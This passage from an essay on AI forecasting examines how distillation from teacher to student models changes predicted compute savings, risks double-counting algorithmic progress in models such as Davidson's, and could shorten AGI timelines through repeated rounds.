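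| Plan | Tasks completed in the year |
|---|---|
| Serve the best model all year | 100 million |
| Generate for three months, then serve the student | 750 million |
| The same, but training and testing delay the student by six months | 300 million |
| No delay, but the student can do only half of the tasks | 136 million |

In the third row, the developer serves the best model while waiting for the student. In the last row, the developer uses the best model for the half that the student can't do.

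Distillation helps in all of these cases, but the gain ranges from 36% to more than sevenfold. A forecaster would therefore need to estimate the delay, the share of tasks that a student can learn, and the generation budget. The forecaster can calculate the budget with the formula used for R1, from the number of tokens the student needs and the number the developer discards.

Developers also choose how to divide their compute, and the best choice changes over time. A company that expects a much better model in six months has less reason to distill the current one. Forecasters usually assume a division instead of calculating the best one. For example, the AI Futures Project's recent forecasting model of AI progress assumes a split of compute between experiments and training.

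### Counting distillation twice

Adding distillation to an existing forecast can count its effect twice and make progress look faster than it is. Forecasters often estimate algorithmic progress from how much the training compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. If some of the newer models learned from a teacher, that trend already includes gains from distillation.

Suppose the required compute falls threefold a year, and a factor of 1.5 of that fall comes from distillation. A forecaster who adds another factor of 1.5 for distillation gets a 4.5-fold fall a year. Over three years, that compounds to a 91-fold fall instead of a 27-fold one.

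The same error can lead a forecaster to predict too short a delay before an AI becomes affordable. Suppose distillation makes the $50,000 task ten times cheaper after six months, and its cost otherwise falls fivefold a year. Distillation cuts the cost to $5,000, and the general fall takes another year to bring it down to the person's price of $1,000. If the forecaster leaves out the general fall during the first six months, the total is 1.5 years. But if the fivefold trend already includes distillation, the correct answer is 2.4 years.

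Davidson's trend is probably less exposed to this problem, since he wrote before developers distilled reasoning models. His evidence included the falling compute needed for image recognition. But his model has a different problem, because it represents all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. Distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to run an existing capability, whereas more effective compute in his model also makes the largest training run more powerful. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that efficiency in training and in running can grow at different rates, but it mostly treats them as one.

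How a forecaster counts savings in running costs can change the predicted date of AGI by years. In Davidson's model, effective compute grows by about 0.5 OOM a year before AI starts to speed up research. If distillation makes a model ten times cheaper to run and a forecaster treats this as general algorithmic progress, the predicted date moves two years earlier. But the developer gains only ten times more inference, which is equivalent to 0.7 OOM of training under Ord's rule, so the date should move 1.4 years earlier. If the model no longer benefits from longer thinking, the date shouldn't move, although more people can afford the existing capabilities.

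### If repeated rounds work

If developers can repeat distillation over many rounds, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, it would raise the best available capability as well as making it cheaper to use.

Davidson's figures give an idea of how much this could matter. He estimates that AGI needs 4 OOM more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks. At 0.5 OOM a year, crossing that gap takes eight years without any help from AI. Now suppose each round uses 100 times the normal inference, worth 1.4 OOM by Ord's rule, and the next model keeps half of the gain. If a round takes six months, the results are:

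| Gain from repeated rounds | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| No rounds | 8 |
| One round of 0.7 OOM | 6.6 |
| Each round gains half as much as the one before | 5.2 |
| Every round gains 0.7 OOM | 2.1 |

The last two rows start with the same gain in the first round, so a forecaster can't tell which of them to expect from a single successful transfer from teacher to student. The published experiments with language models look more like the third row. The table leaves out the chips used for generation, which the developer could otherwise have used for training or for serving customers.

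Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions for such a loop are improving, because smaller models and falling running costs make high-quality reasoning traces cheaper to produce. But Ruiloba Portilla can't observe whether any developer has a working loop, and cheap traces don't ensure that each new model is better than the last.

Forecasts would also need to account for data, which Davidson's model leaves out. He suggests that a fuller version could let developers make up for a lack of compute with better data or training environments. Repeated rounds of distillation would turn inference compute into data, but only as long as developers had suitable problems and a reliable way to check the answers.
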